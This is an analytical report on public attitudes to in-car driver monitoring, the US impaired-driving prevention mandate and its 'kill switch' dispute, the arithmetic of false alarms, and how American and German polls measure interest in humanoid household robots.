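Focus groups help explain why the use of the data matters so much to drivers. *Understanding drivers' perspectives on the use of driver monitoring systems* (Coyne, Hanlon and colleagues, 2024) reports on three focus groups with 17 drivers in Galway, Ireland, held between February and April 2023. None of the drivers had used a driver monitoring system or an automated car. The researchers showed them a two-minute video about both and let them talk for 60 to 90 minutes.

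Participants liked monitoring more than automated driving, mainly because they expected it to leave them in control. One called the alerts "harmless", so long as the system was not "physically braking the car". Another, who sometimes kept driving for the last half hour of a journey when tired, wanted a firmer prompt to pull over than the voice in their own head. A third thought monitoring could help a friend's relative with dementia keep driving, because the family could check that the person was still safe.

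The last suggestion depends on sharing data with other people in a way the family would control. Participants worried much more about companies. Several saw the car as a refuge from the technology that surrounds them elsewhere, and one found it weird that a company might collect hundreds of hours of recordings of their face. Others expected leaks or feared that someone would use the images to make deepfakes.

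Drivers worried that, after a crash, an insurer would treat the sensor data as objective and give less weight to witnesses. One participant, who already paid more for insurance because of health problems, suggested that the car could also reveal a health condition, since high blood pressure might raise a driver's heart rate. The exchange that attracts a healthy, careful driver could therefore put off someone with a medical condition, even if both drive equally well.

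Participants doubted that consent would protect them. One called the choice "coercive" because buying the car seemed to mean signing up for everything. EU law bars third parties from accessing data from distraction and drowsiness warning systems. But Coyne and colleagues point out that data protection law would let a company sell health data from an automated drive to an insurer if the driver explicitly agreed. Making buyers tick a consent box to get the car would do little to reassure people who doubt that consent protects them.

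The video doesn't seem to have caused these worries, and its favourable description didn't stop people from thinking about privacy. One participant called it "all kind of positive", citing the example of never leaving a child behind in the car, then asked what companies were doing with the data. The groups were small and mostly young, though, and one worried person can easily make others in a group worry.

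Some participants suggested that the deal would be fairer if they received the data too. One wanted monthly statistics and perhaps advice against commuting at midnight, which would make sharing data feel like "a two-way relationship". Only about half of the American users in the panel survey looked at their data even occasionally, which suggests that many drivers would ignore such a report, though they might still feel better for having access to it.

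In the interviews at Simon Fraser University in Canada, both companies and other people in the car mattered to participants. Li and colleagues asked each of their 18 participants to consider a personal car, a rental car and a ride-hailing trip, first as the owner and then as someone who didn't own the car. Differences between the answers therefore reflect the imagined role, not differences between car owners and other people.

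Owners worried most about regular drivers who shared the car. One participant, who was paying off a car loan with a roommate, was uneasy that the roommate might have access to the camera or microphone. But sharing also offered some protection. Another participant, who had recently stopped lending out a car, thought that anyone who stole the data would now learn more because it would all be about one person. If an air sensor detected smoke, for example, it would be obvious who smoked.

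When participants thought of themselves as renters or passengers, they worried more about people outside the car, such as its owner, an employer or the next customer. One had often found other people's phone names in a rental car's Bluetooth settings and wondered what other data remained. A driver of a company car did not want the employer to know about eating lunch, making personal calls and singing along to the radio in it. Participants minded sensors less on a short taxi ride, when they could put off a private conversation, than over several days in a rental.

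Participants sometimes welcomed sensors more when they had strangers in the car. One ride-hailing driver refused to make an illegal U-turn for a late passenger, who then complained to the company. The driver avoided a penalty by producing an audio recording. Participants felt more exposed when alone or with friends, because they then treated the car as private. Whether a microphone feels intrusive or protective therefore depends partly on who else is in the car, which a questionnaire about "the driver" can't capture.

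Participants were generally more cautious about cameras and microphones than about heart rate or breathing. In the Salesforce survey, by contrast, about as few people were comfortable with biometrics as with video. This is probably because Salesforce gave facial and physical characteristics as examples of biometrics, while Li and colleagues were discussing bodily signals. The 13% who were comfortable with "biometrics" is therefore a poor estimate of how many people would let a car take their pulse.

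Most participants did not know that heart-rate signals can reveal health conditions or habits, which may also help explain their comfort with the sensors. Some who subscribed to connected services did not realise that insurers might obtain their data. One participant who shared driving data with an insurer was happy to do so, and compared the sensors to colleagues vouching for a good driver.

People who disliked the sensors had few good ways to avoid them. One bought a cover for the cabin camera, while others wore face masks in ride-hailing cars or kept their phone screens turned away. Many hesitated to switch off a sensor because they did not know which other features would stop working. Low rates of switching off may therefore reflect this uncertainty as well as acceptance of the sensors.

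### Whether a better explanation helps

The experiment by Sandhaus and colleagues partly supports the idea that explaining the system might win over people who fear it because they don't understand it. Of three designs for introducing an in-car health camera, participants found the step-by-step introduction the least creepy. They also rated its information as more trustworthy than that of the design that nudged them towards sharing data (1.36 against 0.67). They spent an average of 109 seconds on the step-by-step introduction, compared with 88 on the nudge and 103 on the third design, a page of legal text.

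These are improvements in trust and in feelings related to privacy. The paper's title mentions acceptance, but whether the explanation raised it is unknown. Participants chose whether to accept the terms and whether to share data with the company, but Sandhaus and colleagues do not report how many agreed to either in each design. The nudge was meant to increase sharing, so it could have increased agreement while reducing trust. A clear explanation could lower the number who agree by helping people notice something they object to.

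The researchers conclude that the camera itself is not a problem when the data is used legitimately. The participants had long-term health conditions or disabilities and might benefit directly from a car that detects a medical emergency, so other drivers could be less accepting of the camera. Meili Technologies, which provided an in-car health monitoring platform as a reference for the design, paid for the participants' rewards.

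A second part of the experiment compared three versions of what people saw while the camera was running: no picture, live video of the participant with a mesh of points over the face, and the same video blurred. Participants found the blurred picture less creepy than the clear one (−0.63 against −0.13, where lower means less creepy). Their trust in how the company would use the data did not differ significantly between the three versions, which makes sense because blurring the picture on the driver's screen doesn't change what the company receives.

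## The US law on impaired drivers and the "kill switch" dispute

In 2021, the US Congress passed the Infrastructure Investment and Jobs Act. Section 24220 directs the transport secretary to require impaired-driving prevention technology in new passenger vehicles. The technology detects a drunk or otherwise impaired driver and prevents or limits driving.

Supporters call the measure the HALT Drunk Driving Act, while opponents call it the "kill switch" mandate. *New JAMA Study Shows Most Americans Support Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2023), from the campaign group Mothers Against Drunk Driving (MADD), explains that the HALT name honours the Abbas family of Michigan, whose five members died when a drunk driver hit them in 2019.

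### What the law orders

NHTSA, the road-safety regulator, quotes the legal definition in its February 2026 report to Congress. A car could meet it in three ways:

- It monitors how the person is driving and identifies whether they may be impaired.
- It detects whether the driver's blood alcohol is at or above the legal limit.
- It combines the two.

The detection must be accurate and passive, so a device the driver has to blow into would not qualify. On detecting impairment, the car must be able to "prevent or limit" its own operation. Limiting operation could mean something milder than preventing the car from starting, and NHTSA has not yet decided what the car should do.

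The first option covers more than alcohol. A car that wouldn't move for a sober but exhausted driver might comply with the law, so it isn't always obvious what would count as a false alarm.

The car would take the measurement and respond to it by itself, and nothing in the definition gives the government a way to stop a car. The Ron Paul Institute's *US House of Representatives Refuses to Kill the Automobile ‘Kill Switch’ Mandate* (2026) wrongly claims that the law "empowers government to remotely disable the vehicles". Consumer Reports' *No, Your Car Isn’t Getting a 'Kill Switch' in 2027* rejects the idea of a government-controlled switch and adds that 2027 model-year cars won't have to detect drunkenness. The label "kill switch" is partly fair because the equipment could stop someone from using their own car, but it also suggests that a person somewhere would operate the switch.

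Supporters overstate their case too. A May 2026 letter from MADD, the motoring organisation AAA and four other groups, *End Drunk Driving by Opposing H.R. 1137* (MADD, 2026), claims that the law "does not permit" technology that tracks a car's location, stores personal driving data or sends it to third parties. The law's definition of the technology contains no such ban. The lawyer Joseph Lazzarotti wrote that the "statute is silent" on what happens to the data, in an article quoted by Roberts (2026) in *‘Kill Switch’ Drunk Driving Prevention Technology Raises Concerns for Grassroots Activists*. NHTSA hasn't written its rule yet, but it could include limits, as the EU did for distraction warnings.

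### Five years without a rule

Congress set a deadline of 15 November 2024 for a final rule. NHTSA asked for public comments in January 2024 and received more than 3,000 distinct ones, but missed the deadline. *KILL-SWITCH UPDATE* (Fix, 2026), a column critical of the mandate, reported on 24 October 2026 that the agency had neither issued nor formally proposed regulations.

The law allows an extension of up to three years, to 15 November 2027. Carmakers would then have two to three years to fit the equipment, so a rule issued on that date would not apply to new cars until late 2029 or 2030. NHTSA may need longer. The law requires its annual reports to include an expected timeline, but the February report gives no date.

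The main obstacle is still that no passive alcohol sensor is ready for production. Several states are testing breath sensors in their own vehicles, but the driver has to direct a breath at this version. NHTSA also has to devise an objective test so that manufacturers can know in advance whether a car will pass. It has built a prototype device that imitates a drunk person's breath, but is still looking for an equivalent for touch sensors. NHTSA also lists "consumer acceptance", privacy and cybersecurity as unresolved issues, so the opinion polls have some practical importance.

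Opponents in Congress have tried to block the mandate before the technology arrives. In November 2023 the House of Representatives rejected a proposal by Thomas Massie, a Kentucky Republican, to withhold funding from the mandate. The vote was 229 to 201, according to The Federalist's *House Republicans Help Dems Preserve ‘Kill Switch’ Mandate* (2023). Massie tried again in January 2026 and lost by a wider margin, 268 to 164.

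Scott Perry of Pennsylvania introduced the No Kill Switches in Cars Act in February 2025 to repeal the requirement, but the Dallas Express reported that it was still in committee in April 2026. That month, Chip Roy of Texas proposed repeal in a single sentence, in Roy (2026), *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119-27*. Perry was still campaigning in July, citing privacy and cost, according to McGreevy (2026), in *Joe Biden mandated all new vehicles come installed with a 'kill switch.'*

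The opponents' best result so far came in June 2026. The House Appropriations Committee voted 34 to 27 for a spending bill that would bar the use of funds to develop the rule (Bloomberg Government, *House Panel Moves Bill Blocking Drunk Driving ‘Kill Switch’*, 2026). The ban would cover only fiscal year 2027, so on its own it would delay the rule without repealing the law. The full House had not taken up the bill when Roberts wrote about it at the end of June.

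### How 91% and 65% can both be true

Polls on this technology all find majority support, but the size of the majority varies a lot. The oldest of the main surveys is a 2009 telephone survey of US adults, reported by researchers at the insurers' institute IIHS in *Attitudes toward in-vehicle advanced alcohol detection technology* (McCartt, Wells and Teoh, 2010).

MADD then commissioned two polls from Ipsos, one before Congress passed the law (*Consumers Support Drunk Driving Prevention Systems in Cars*) and one after (*Americans Overwhelmingly Support Auto Technology that Stops Drunk Drivers*, 2022). Researchers at Johns Hopkins University ran a survey in 2022 (Ehsani, Michael et al., *Public Support for Vehicle Technology to Prevent Operation by Impaired Drivers*, 2023). The most recent result comes from the AAA Foundation's yearly survey of drivers (Zhang and Steinbach, *2024 Traffic Safety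 Culture Index*, 2025).

| Survey | Who answered | What they judged | In favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| McCartt and colleagues | US adults, 2009 | Alcohol detection in all vehicles is a good idea, "assuming the technology is reliable" | 64% |
| MADD | 1,016 adults, March 2021 | Technology to prevent drunk driving is a good idea | 89% |
| | | Congress should require it in all new vehicles | 77% |
| Ehsani and colleagues | 2,274 adults, May–June 2022 | Impairment prevention should be standard in all new vehicles | 64.9% |
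| | | The mandate that Congress passed | 63.4% |
| MADD | 1,030 adults, October 2022 | Technology to prevent drunk driving is a good idea | 91% |
| | | The mandate that Congress passed | 82% |
| Zhang and Steinbach | 2,704 drivers, August 2024 | Requiring all new cars to have technology that "will not let the car start" if the driver is over the limit | 67% |

The four surveys since 2021 used probability panels, so an excess of volunteers who like technology is unlikely to explain the differences. MADD's polls and the AAA Foundation's survey used the same one, Ipsos's KnowledgePanel.

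Part of the gap between 91% and 65% arises because some people like the technology but don't want a law requiring it. In MADD's 2022 poll, 91% supported the technology and 82% supported a mandate, so at least 9% of respondents supported the first but not the second. In the trade press, Automotive Fleet's *9 Out of 10 Americans Support Passive Technology to Halt Drunk Drivers* blurred this distinction by reporting that 91% support equipping all new cars, although the figure for the mandate was 82%.

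MADD's poll still found almost 19 points more support for the mandate than the Johns Hopkins survey did, though the two were only five months apart. The answer options may account for some of this. Ehsani and colleagues used a five-point scale, which normally has a neutral middle, and counted only the two favourable answers as support. If 20% of people chose the middle, and three quarters of them would have leaned towards support if they had to take a side, support would rise from 65% to 80%.

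But the AAA Foundation's question had no middle option, and still only 67% of respondents supported the requirement (35% strongly and 32% somewhat), while 13% strongly opposed it. The wording is a more likely reason for this lower figure. MADD's release describes technology "integrated into a car's electronics to prevent drunk driving", an aim that hardly anyone opposes, whereas the AAA Foundation told people what the car would do to the driver. The wording can't explain the whole difference, though, because the AAA Foundation also asked two years later, when the political dispute was better known, and surveyed drivers rather than all adults.

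A sponsor's views alone don't determine a poll's result. AAA supports the law as firmly as MADD does, yet its foundation asked one of the bluntest questions and found one of the lower levels of support. In its announcement, AAA (2025) used gentler wording than the questionnaire. It wrote that 67% support requiring "alcohol-impairment prevention technology" and didn't mention that the car won't start.

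The safest estimate of support for a legal requirement is about two thirds. Even that is high for a device that restricts drivers. When Ehsani and colleagues asked about several other technologies, only 31% of respondents wanted speed limiters in all new vehicles, and 37% wanted phone blocking. Support was higher for warnings, which leave the decision to the driver. Speed warnings got 53%, and fatigue warnings were the most popular at 77%.

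People seem much more willing to restrict behaviour they don't recognise in themselves. In the AAA Foundation's survey, 7% of drivers admitted to driving in the past month when they might have been over the alcohol limit, but half admitted to exceeding a freeway speed limit by 15 mph. McCartt and colleagues found that support for alcohol detection was highest among people who don't drink, but most drinkers also supported it, including most of those who thought they might have driven while over the alcohol limit.

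Support also depends on price. In MADD's 2022 poll, 78% said they would be more likely to support the technology if it came at no extra cost, and most of McCartt and colleagues' respondents thought a reasonable price was under $500. Carmakers probably can't provide the equipment for free, but they may include its cost in the price of the car without listing it separately.

### Nobody has tested the words "kill switch"

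No published poll appears to have used the phrase "kill switch" or to have described the technology in different ways to randomly chosen groups, so the phrase's effect on public support is unknown. It may well be negative, since American drivers in an earlier wording test liked phone settings described as "preventing" use less than those described as "helping" them avoid it, though that result may not apply to cars.

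The closest thing to a framing test is a study summarised in *Safety Seminar* (2025), from the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, a carmakers' trade group. Support for the technology fell from 87% to 76% as people learned more about it, and strong support fell from 62% to 36%. The share who supported it only somewhat must therefore have risen from 25% to 40%, so more people became lukewarm than stopped supporting it.

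The result suggests that early enthusiasm is easily lost, but it's hard to conclude more because the Alliance's summary includes neither the sample size nor the information people received. Reading about false alarms would lower support for almost any technology, while reading about crash victims might have raised it. The Alliance represents companies that would have to install the equipment and answer to customers whose cars wouldn't start, so it has an interest in showing that the public has doubts. It also calls for more research on "messaging", which could mean correcting misunderstandings or finding words that hide the drawbacks.

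A pollster could test the label's effect properly and inexpensively by randomly splitting 1,000 people into two halves and asking one about "technology that prevents drunk driving" and the other about "a kill switch that prevents drunk driving". With support around 65%, the margin of error on the difference would be about 6 points, small enough to detect a large effect. A third version of the question could mention that the car alone makes the decision, to test whether this correction restores any support lost because of the label.

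The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Attitudes Towards Impaired Driving Countermeasures* (2025) announced a national survey on what might put people off these countermeasures, including privacy, accuracy, inconvenience and price. The researchers planned to draw on social media posts when writing the questionnaire, so they have probably seen the phrase "kill switch".

### Touch, breath or camera

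In 2020 an online survey asked 1,001 American drivers aged 21 or over about the alcohol sensors that carmakers and NHTSA have been developing together since 2008. A breath sensor would measure alcohol in the driver's normal breath, and a touch sensor would shine infrared light into a fingertip resting on the start button or steering wheel. According to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Survey of 1,001 U.S. Participants on In-Vehicle Alcohol Detection Technology* (2024), 66% considered the touch sensor potentially effective and 64% the breath sensor. When asked about their next vehicle, 57% were receptive to having the touch sensor and 54% the breath sensor.

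Those figures are higher than in 2009, when 42% of drivers said they would want a detector in their next vehicle as an option at a reasonable price. But people can be receptive to a device without wanting to buy it, so opinion may not have changed. Many of the people who said no in 2009 weren't hostile to the device. Of the 54% who didn't want it, 44% said they didn't drink, which is about 24% of all drivers (0.54 × 0.44 ≈ 0.24). People who don't drink can reasonably decline to pay for a detector and still want one in everyone else's car.

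Patibandla and Greer (2025), in *Evaluating Driver Perceptions of Integrated Safety Monitoring Systems*, compared alcohol sensors with cameras. They conclude that their 115 respondents preferred unobtrusive systems such as eye tracking to breath sensing. Their own averages show the opposite, on a scale from 1 to 5:

| System | Average comfort |
|---|---|
| Breath test that locks the ignition | 3.72 |
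| Passive breath monitoring throughout the drive | 3.66 |
| Eye tracking | 3.24 |
| Tracking of posture and hand placement | 3.17 |

The gap of about half a point between the breath test and eye tracking is unlikely to be due to chance. One possible reason is that a breath test is a single check, while a camera monitors the driver continuously. A sober driver may also feel more confident of passing a breath test than of moving their eyes correctly for an hour.

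The sample does not represent the public well, however. Patibandla and Greer recruited through flyers at research labs and through local contacts in technology and education, and just over half of the respondents had a master's degree or doctorate. The result is mainly a reason not to assume that people will find a camera less intrusive because it doesn't touch them.

Respondents were also a little more lenient with themselves than with others. When they picked what a car should do after detecting a drunk driver, contacting the authorities made up 14% of the responses for other people's cars and 9% of those for their own. Pulling over was about equally popular for both. Most respondents (62%) wanted the car to process data locally, and only 9% preferred the cloud.

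### What "if reliable" would require

McCartt and colleagues asked people to assume that the technology was reliable. The same assumption is implicit in the later questions, because the description of a car that won't start "if the driver's alcohol level is over the legal limit" suggests that the car always measures that level correctly.

NHTSA doubts that any system will be so accurate soon. Americans make about 227 billion driving trips a year, and the agency warns that even 99.9% accuracy could mean "millions to tens of millions" of errors annually. These include sober drivers whom the car stops and drunk drivers whom it doesn't. NHTSA's own trip figure gives a much larger number:

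227 billion × 0.001 = 227 million errors a year.

NHTSA doesn't show how it arrived at its lower range. It may have assumed that only some cars would have the equipment at first. If one trip in ten were in an equipped car, there would be about 23 million errors.

Nearly all the errors would affect sober people, because nearly all trips are sober. NHTSA cites an estimate of 127 million episodes of alcohol-impaired driving in 2020. Suppose that each episode is one trip and that the system is right 99.9% of the time about drunk and sober drivers alike. It would miss only about 127,000 drunk trips and catch the rest, but it would also wrongly flag about 227 million sober ones. The chance that a flagged driver was actually drunk would be

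127 / (127 + 227) ≈ 36%.

So almost two thirds of the drivers the technology stopped would be sober. Someone who makes two trips a day would have a false alarm about once every 16 months (730 × 0.001 = 0.73 a year). Many Subaru owners hear unwanted beeps far more often, but being wrongly stopped from driving could make someone miss a shift at work.

The calculation probably overstates the risk of error for people who have drunk nothing. A breath or touch sensor is more likely to misjudge a driver with a blood alcohol concentration of 0.07 than one at zero, and NHTSA describes the present error rate as unacceptably high "around the legal limit". The rate could be far below 0.1% for someone who has drunk nothing. This may not hold for a camera that infers drunkenness from glances and swerving, since a tired or unwell driver may look much the same as a drunk one.

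A second reading would help if the errors were random, because two independent readings that are each wrong one time in 1,000 would both be wrong only one time in a million. But if a drunk passenger's breath causes an error in the first reading, it may well cause the same error in the second.

The 64% is therefore closer to an upper limit on support than to a forecast. People who thought a reliable detector was a bad idea would be unlikely to welcome an unreliable one, and some of those in favour would presumably change their minds after experiencing or hearing about a false alarm. None of the polls shows how many. Support wouldn't necessarily collapse, because people put up with other safety equipment that sometimes goes wrong.

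Patibandla and Greer did ask what rate of false alarms people would accept. About 30% of respondents chose 10%, and 24% chose zero. At 10%, a person making two trips a day would be wrongly flagged about every five days, which few respondents probably realized. A question about "one false alarm a year" would be much easier to answer sensibly. Zero is also unrealistic, because a car that never stopped a sober driver would have to let many drunk ones drive.

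### Autonomy, due process and lives saved

In a 2009 survey, 30% of adults called alcohol detection a bad idea. About a third of these opponents, or roughly 10% of all adults, mentioned privacy or government interference. Another 20% of the opponents said that not all drivers need screening. These were minority concerns then, but they now dominate the campaign for repeal.

Some critics worry more about what may follow the law than about the law itself. In a statement on IssueVoter's *Repeal drunk and impaired driving technology mandate?*, Clyde Wayne Crews of the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that the technology "will not be confined to one narrow purpose". MADD and its allies answer that the sensors would intervene only if the driver is drunk, and that there is no mechanism for shutting a car down remotely.

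The supporters describe the law correctly on remote control, but their answer doesn't address Crews's concern about later uses, and the law's definition already covers impairment other than drunkenness. Their answer also doesn't address the fear of hacking. Lazzarotti warns of an attack on a whole fleet of cars, which a criminal could attempt whether or not Congress had authorised remote control. Whether such an attack is possible depends on how carmakers connect the equipment to the rest of the car, which NHTSA could regulate.

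Consumer Reports sensibly suggests that the sensors should collect only the data they need, process it locally and send nothing to the manufacturer or data brokers. Its privacy specialist, Justin Brookman, expects people to avoid or try to defeat systems that ignore privacy. Including these limits in the rule would weaken much of the surveillance argument, though people could still object to being stopped by their own car.

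That objection is often about due process. Nearly 200 Texas activists wrote to Senator Ted Cruz that the technology could "convict a driver in real-time" without a court or a jury. Supporters compare it with safety features such as seatbelt reminders and automatic emergency braking.

A car that won't start is not much like either a conviction or a seatbelt reminder. It imposes no fine or criminal record, but unlike a reminder, it can keep a sober driver from leaving, with nobody to appeal to at the roadside. A closer comparison is a seatbelt interlock, which stops the car from being driven until the belt is fastened, and 57% of Ehsani and colleagues' respondents wanted one in all new vehicles. But a driver can fasten a seatbelt in two seconds, while a driver wrongly classified as drunk may have no such remedy.

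The public seems more willing to accept these devices for convicted drivers than for everyone. In 2009, 84% supported alcohol interlocks for convicted drunk drivers, 20 points more than supported detection for everyone. The AAA Foundation found 69% in favour of speed-limiting devices for people convicted of serious speeding, while fewer than a third of the Johns Hopkins respondents wanted limiters in every new vehicle.

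Interlocks for offenders are the obvious alternative to a universal mandate, and NHTSA considers them effective. Patibandla and Greer cite research from New Mexico in which 2.6% of first offenders with an interlock reoffended each year, compared with 7.1% of those without one. After the devices were removed, the first group's rate rose to 4.9%. According to the Alliance's seminar summary, high-risk offenders often refuse the devices. Interlocks for offenders also don't stop drunk drivers whom the police have never caught.

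The Reason Foundation's *Examining ignition kill switch mandates for technology that isn’t ready* argues for simpler measures, which it says are often more effective than unproven technology. Supporters of the law point to the number of lives at stake. Alcohol-impaired driving crashes killed 12,429 people in the United States in 2023 and, according to Consumer Reports, 11,904 in 2024. MADD and its allies, citing IIHS, say the law would save more than 10,000 lives a year once fully in effect.

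That would prevent more than four fifths of the deaths, so the estimate assumes that the equipment works, nearly every car has it, and few people get around it. Replacing the cars now on the road could take decades. The estimate is a reasonable measure of what is possible eventually, but the reduction in the first few years will probably be much smaller.

Supporters have also responded to the concern about false alarms. An expert working group on the technology, whose co-chairs include a MADD official, concluded that introducing it early would do far more good than waiting for a flawless version. The group would not require the first systems to intervene in a moving car, which would avoid one of the worst outcomes, a car stopping in a traffic lane. Opponents raise that danger in their letter to Cruz, and NHTSA shares their concern.

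Whether the benefits really are larger depends on what a false alarm costs. NHTSA puts the economic and social cost of a road death at about $14.1 million. If the technology saved 10,000 lives a year and produced 227 million false alarms, the benefit in lives would outweigh the false alarms as long as each one cost less than

(10,000 × $14.1 million) / 227 million ≈ $620.

A five-minute delay costs far less than that, but a missed flight could cost more, and being stranded at night a great deal more. At 99% accuracy there would be ten times as many false alarms, and the break-even cost would fall to about $62. The calculation leaves out the price of the equipment and the injuries the mandate would prevent.

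Based on these rough figures, the working group could well be right about a system that is 99.9% accurate and only delays the driver briefly. But NHTSA knows of no technology claimed to be anywhere near that accurate. Even with such a system, drivers may not accept this trade-off, because the people affected by a false alarm have done nothing wrong and will never know whether the same equipment saved their lives by stopping someone else.

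## Polls on humanoid household robots, 2025 and 2026

Polls on household robots disagree on whether a majority supports them, whereas polls on alcohol detection in cars found majority support whatever the wording. In the United States in 2025, Altman Solon's *Humanoid Home Robots* (2025) found that 65% of people were interested in owning an advanced home robot, YouGov found that 38% were interested in a robot for household tasks, and the polling company Verasight found that 11% were likely to buy a robot "like Optimus", Tesla's planned humanoid (*Buying an Optimus-like robot assistant remains unlikely*).

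| | Altman Solon | YouGov | Verasight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | Published November 2025 | 30–31 January 2025 | 1–6 August 2025 |
| Sample | Over 1,000 US consumers | 1,247 US adults, online | 1,000 US adults |
| Sponsor | Itself, a technology consulting firm | Itself | Itself |
| What people judged | Interest in owning an advanced home robot | Interest in having a robot to assist with household tasks | "How likely are you to buy a robot assistant like Optimus?" |
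| Price | Separate question | Separate question | None given |
| Favourable answers | 65% | 38% | 11% |

Only the Verasight column gives the exact question. The other two descriptions come from the organisations' summaries.

### Interest, purchase and a famous name

The figures in the table fall by 27 points from each row to the next. If all three samples were random, chance would account for only about 4 points of each drop.

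The gap between 38% and 11% is the easier one to explain, because Verasight asked about buying. Someone who would want a robot at $3,000 but expects Optimus to cost several times that could truthfully tell one pollster they were interested and another that they were unlikely to buy. Altman Solon's results are consistent with this, since about 5% of its respondents would pay $10,000 or more, which is much closer to Verasight's 11% than to the 65% who were interested.

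Verasight's respondents had to guess both the price of Optimus and when they might be able to buy it. The robot was not on sale, and more than a year later Tesla had still not announced a consumer price. Half of the respondents chose "extremely unlikely", the lowest of seven options, while 16% chose the neutral middle. Some of those who chose "extremely unlikely" may never want a humanoid, but others may have meant only that they wouldn't buy one soon.

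The name may have put some people off too. "Like Optimus" reminds people of Tesla, Elon Musk and a particular metal-and-plastic body, and means little to those who haven't heard of the robot. Altman Solon found that respondents tended either to love or to hate the Optimus design, which appealed strongly to men but scored lower overall than softer-looking humanoids. That finding concerns the robot's appearance, not Tesla. Verasight did not weight its sample by political party, which could matter if opinions of Tesla follow party lines.

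There is better evidence that the maker matters in GFU and Oliver Wyman's *Hier Sind die Roboter* (2025), an online survey of about 1,300 people in Germany. GFU is an industry association for home and consumer technology, and Oliver Wyman is a consulting firm. They asked which kinds of company people would trust to make a household robot:

| Kind of company | Share who trust it |
|---|---|
| European household appliance makers | 69% |
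| International household appliance makers | 62% |
| Specialised robot makers | 56% |
| International consumer electronics makers | 52% |
| General technology companies | 44% |
| AI companies | 27% |

The same people judged every kind of company, so the 42-point range can't come from differences between samples. The result is unfavorable for the companies now building humanoids, few of which have ever made home appliances. But it may partly reflect familiarity with the makers' existing products, and a trusted appliance brand could lose its advantage if its first robot performed poorly.

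These findings don't show by how many points the word "Optimus" lowered the result. To find out, Verasight would have to leave the name out of the question for a random half of its respondents.

### What counts as a yes

The gap between 65% and 38% is harder to explain because both figures measure interest and neither question named a brand. The descriptions differed, however. "Advanced" suggests a machine that works well, while a robot "to assist with household tasks" could be little more than a vacuum cleaner. Timing may also have raised Altman Solon's 65%, which was published soon after 1X launched its humanoid, NEO. But a real rise of 27 points in ten months would be very unusual. Only 15% of Altman Solon's respondents called themselves very or extremely familiar with such robots, so most were reacting mainly to the description.

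The gap between Altman Solon and YouGov could also depend on how each company counted mild interest. *Smart Home 2026* (Rohleder, 2026) reports a telephone survey of 1,159 people aged 16 and over, conducted for the German digital industry association Bitkom in June and July 2026. Asked whether they could in principle imagine using a humanoid robot in their household, 18% said "yes, definitely" and 30% said "probably yes". The usual summary is that 48% are open to a humanoid, but a stricter analyst could report 18% from the same answers. That 30-point difference is larger than the gap between Altman Solon and YouGov.

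Answers in the middle of the scale also affect comparisons between polls. In May 2025, GFU and Oliver Wyman asked Germans whether they could imagine having support from a robot in the next five to ten years, and 36% could. Bitkom's figure a year later was 48%, but the shares who refused do not suggest as sharp a rise in acceptance.

| | GFU and Oliver Wyman, 2025 | Rohleder, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Could imagine it | 36% | 48% |
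| Could not imagine it | 37% | 47% |
| Neither | 27% | 6% |

Both sides grew by about the same amount, and almost all of the growth came from people who had given neither answer. Bitkom's only middle option was "don't know", so people with mixed feelings had to lean one way. The surveys also differed in method and wording, but they all show Germans split almost evenly. Bitkom's *Haushaltsroboter erobern das Eigenheim* (2017) reported that 42% could imagine using a household robot. That question wasn't limited to humanoids, and Bitkom counted the 15% who already had a robot separately, so the result can't be used to measure a trend.

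GFU and Oliver Wyman's respondents were much more optimistic about the effects, with 67% expecting household robots to have a positive influence on their personal lives in the next five to ten years. Only 36% could imagine a robot supporting them, and another 27% didn't say either way. Even if all of these people expected a positive influence, they would make up only 63% of respondents, so at least 4% expected one but couldn't imagine a robot supporting them. They may have been thinking of a relative's robot, or they may not have compared their two answers.

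About half of Altman Solon's respondents had reservations about a humanoid in the home, mostly because they found it physically dangerous or intimidating. Since 65% were interested, at least 15% or so must have been both interested and uneasy. Worry and approval also coexisted in the nine-country survey of drivers.

### What people would pay

Altman Solon found that 69% of respondents would not pay more than $5,000 for a home robot, and that 25% would not buy one at any price. Consulting.us' *Consumers interested in home robots, but not willing to pay up yet* (2025) gives the first figure as 68%. The 69% presumably includes the 25%, which would leave up to 31% willing to pay more than $5,000.

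YouGov's respondents named much lower sums. About a third (32%) would spend less than $500, another 20% between $501 and $1,000, and 24% between $1,001 and $5,000. Income made a large difference:

| Yearly income | Would pay up to $1,000 | Would pay $1,001 to $5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Under $40,000 | 61% | 14% |
| $40,000 to $79,999 | 58% | 24% |
| Over $80,000 | 37% | 38% |

These answers are not a sales forecast. While 76% of adults chose an amount up to $5,000, only 38% were interested in a robot at all, so at least half of those who chose such an amount were not interested. The lowest range, less than $500, also included zero, so someone who wanted nothing to do with robots could reasonably have picked it.

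Germans seem more generous. Bitkom's *Humanoide Haushaltsroboter wären vielen mehrere Tausend Euro wert* (2026) announced in September that 28% would pay at least 5,000 euros for a humanoid household robot, and that 42% expected such robots to become part of everyday life. The breakdown in Matta, in *5.000 Euro für einen Roboter, den es noch gar nicht gibt*, is a little odd:

- 15% would pay something, but less than 5,000 euros;
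- 23% would pay between 5,000 and 10,000 euros;
- 5% would pay 10,000 euros or more.

Almost twice as many people chose 5,000 euros or more as chose less, whereas for most products the cheapest range attracts the most buyers. The ranges may have influenced what people thought a humanoid should cost. Offering 6,000 euros doesn't seem extravagant when the lowest option runs up to 5,000, but the same sum would be near the top of YouGov's scale. The surveys also asked about different products, and people expect to pay more for a humanoid than for an unspecified household robot. Rohleder, who runs Bitkom, called it remarkable that people would pay 5,000 euros for a device that doesn't exist yet. But nobody in the survey had to pay, and Bitkom represents companies that would like to sell such devices.

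The American and German results are closest in the highest price range, where about 5% in each country would pay 10,000 or more in their own currency. In a sample of 1,000, that is 50 people, so a few careless or joking answers would change the figure noticeably. Still, the figure is probably the best guide to demand at current prices, and 5% of American adults would be over 12 million people.

Humanoid household robots are priced well above most people's budgets. NEO costs $20,000, and Altman Solon gives the same target price for Figure 03, a humanoid from the American company Figure AI. Oliver Wyman put the cost of a humanlike household robot at 35,000 euros in 2025 and expected it to fall to 15,000 by 2035. If that forecast is right and budgets don't change, at least 95% of Germans would still consider the robot too expensive in 2035.

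Altman Solon tries to justify the $5,000 limit by the time a robot would save. Just over half of respondents (54%) expected it to save them six hours a week or less, and 61% would pay at most $14 for each hour. Over a year that comes to

6 × $14 × 52 = $4,368.

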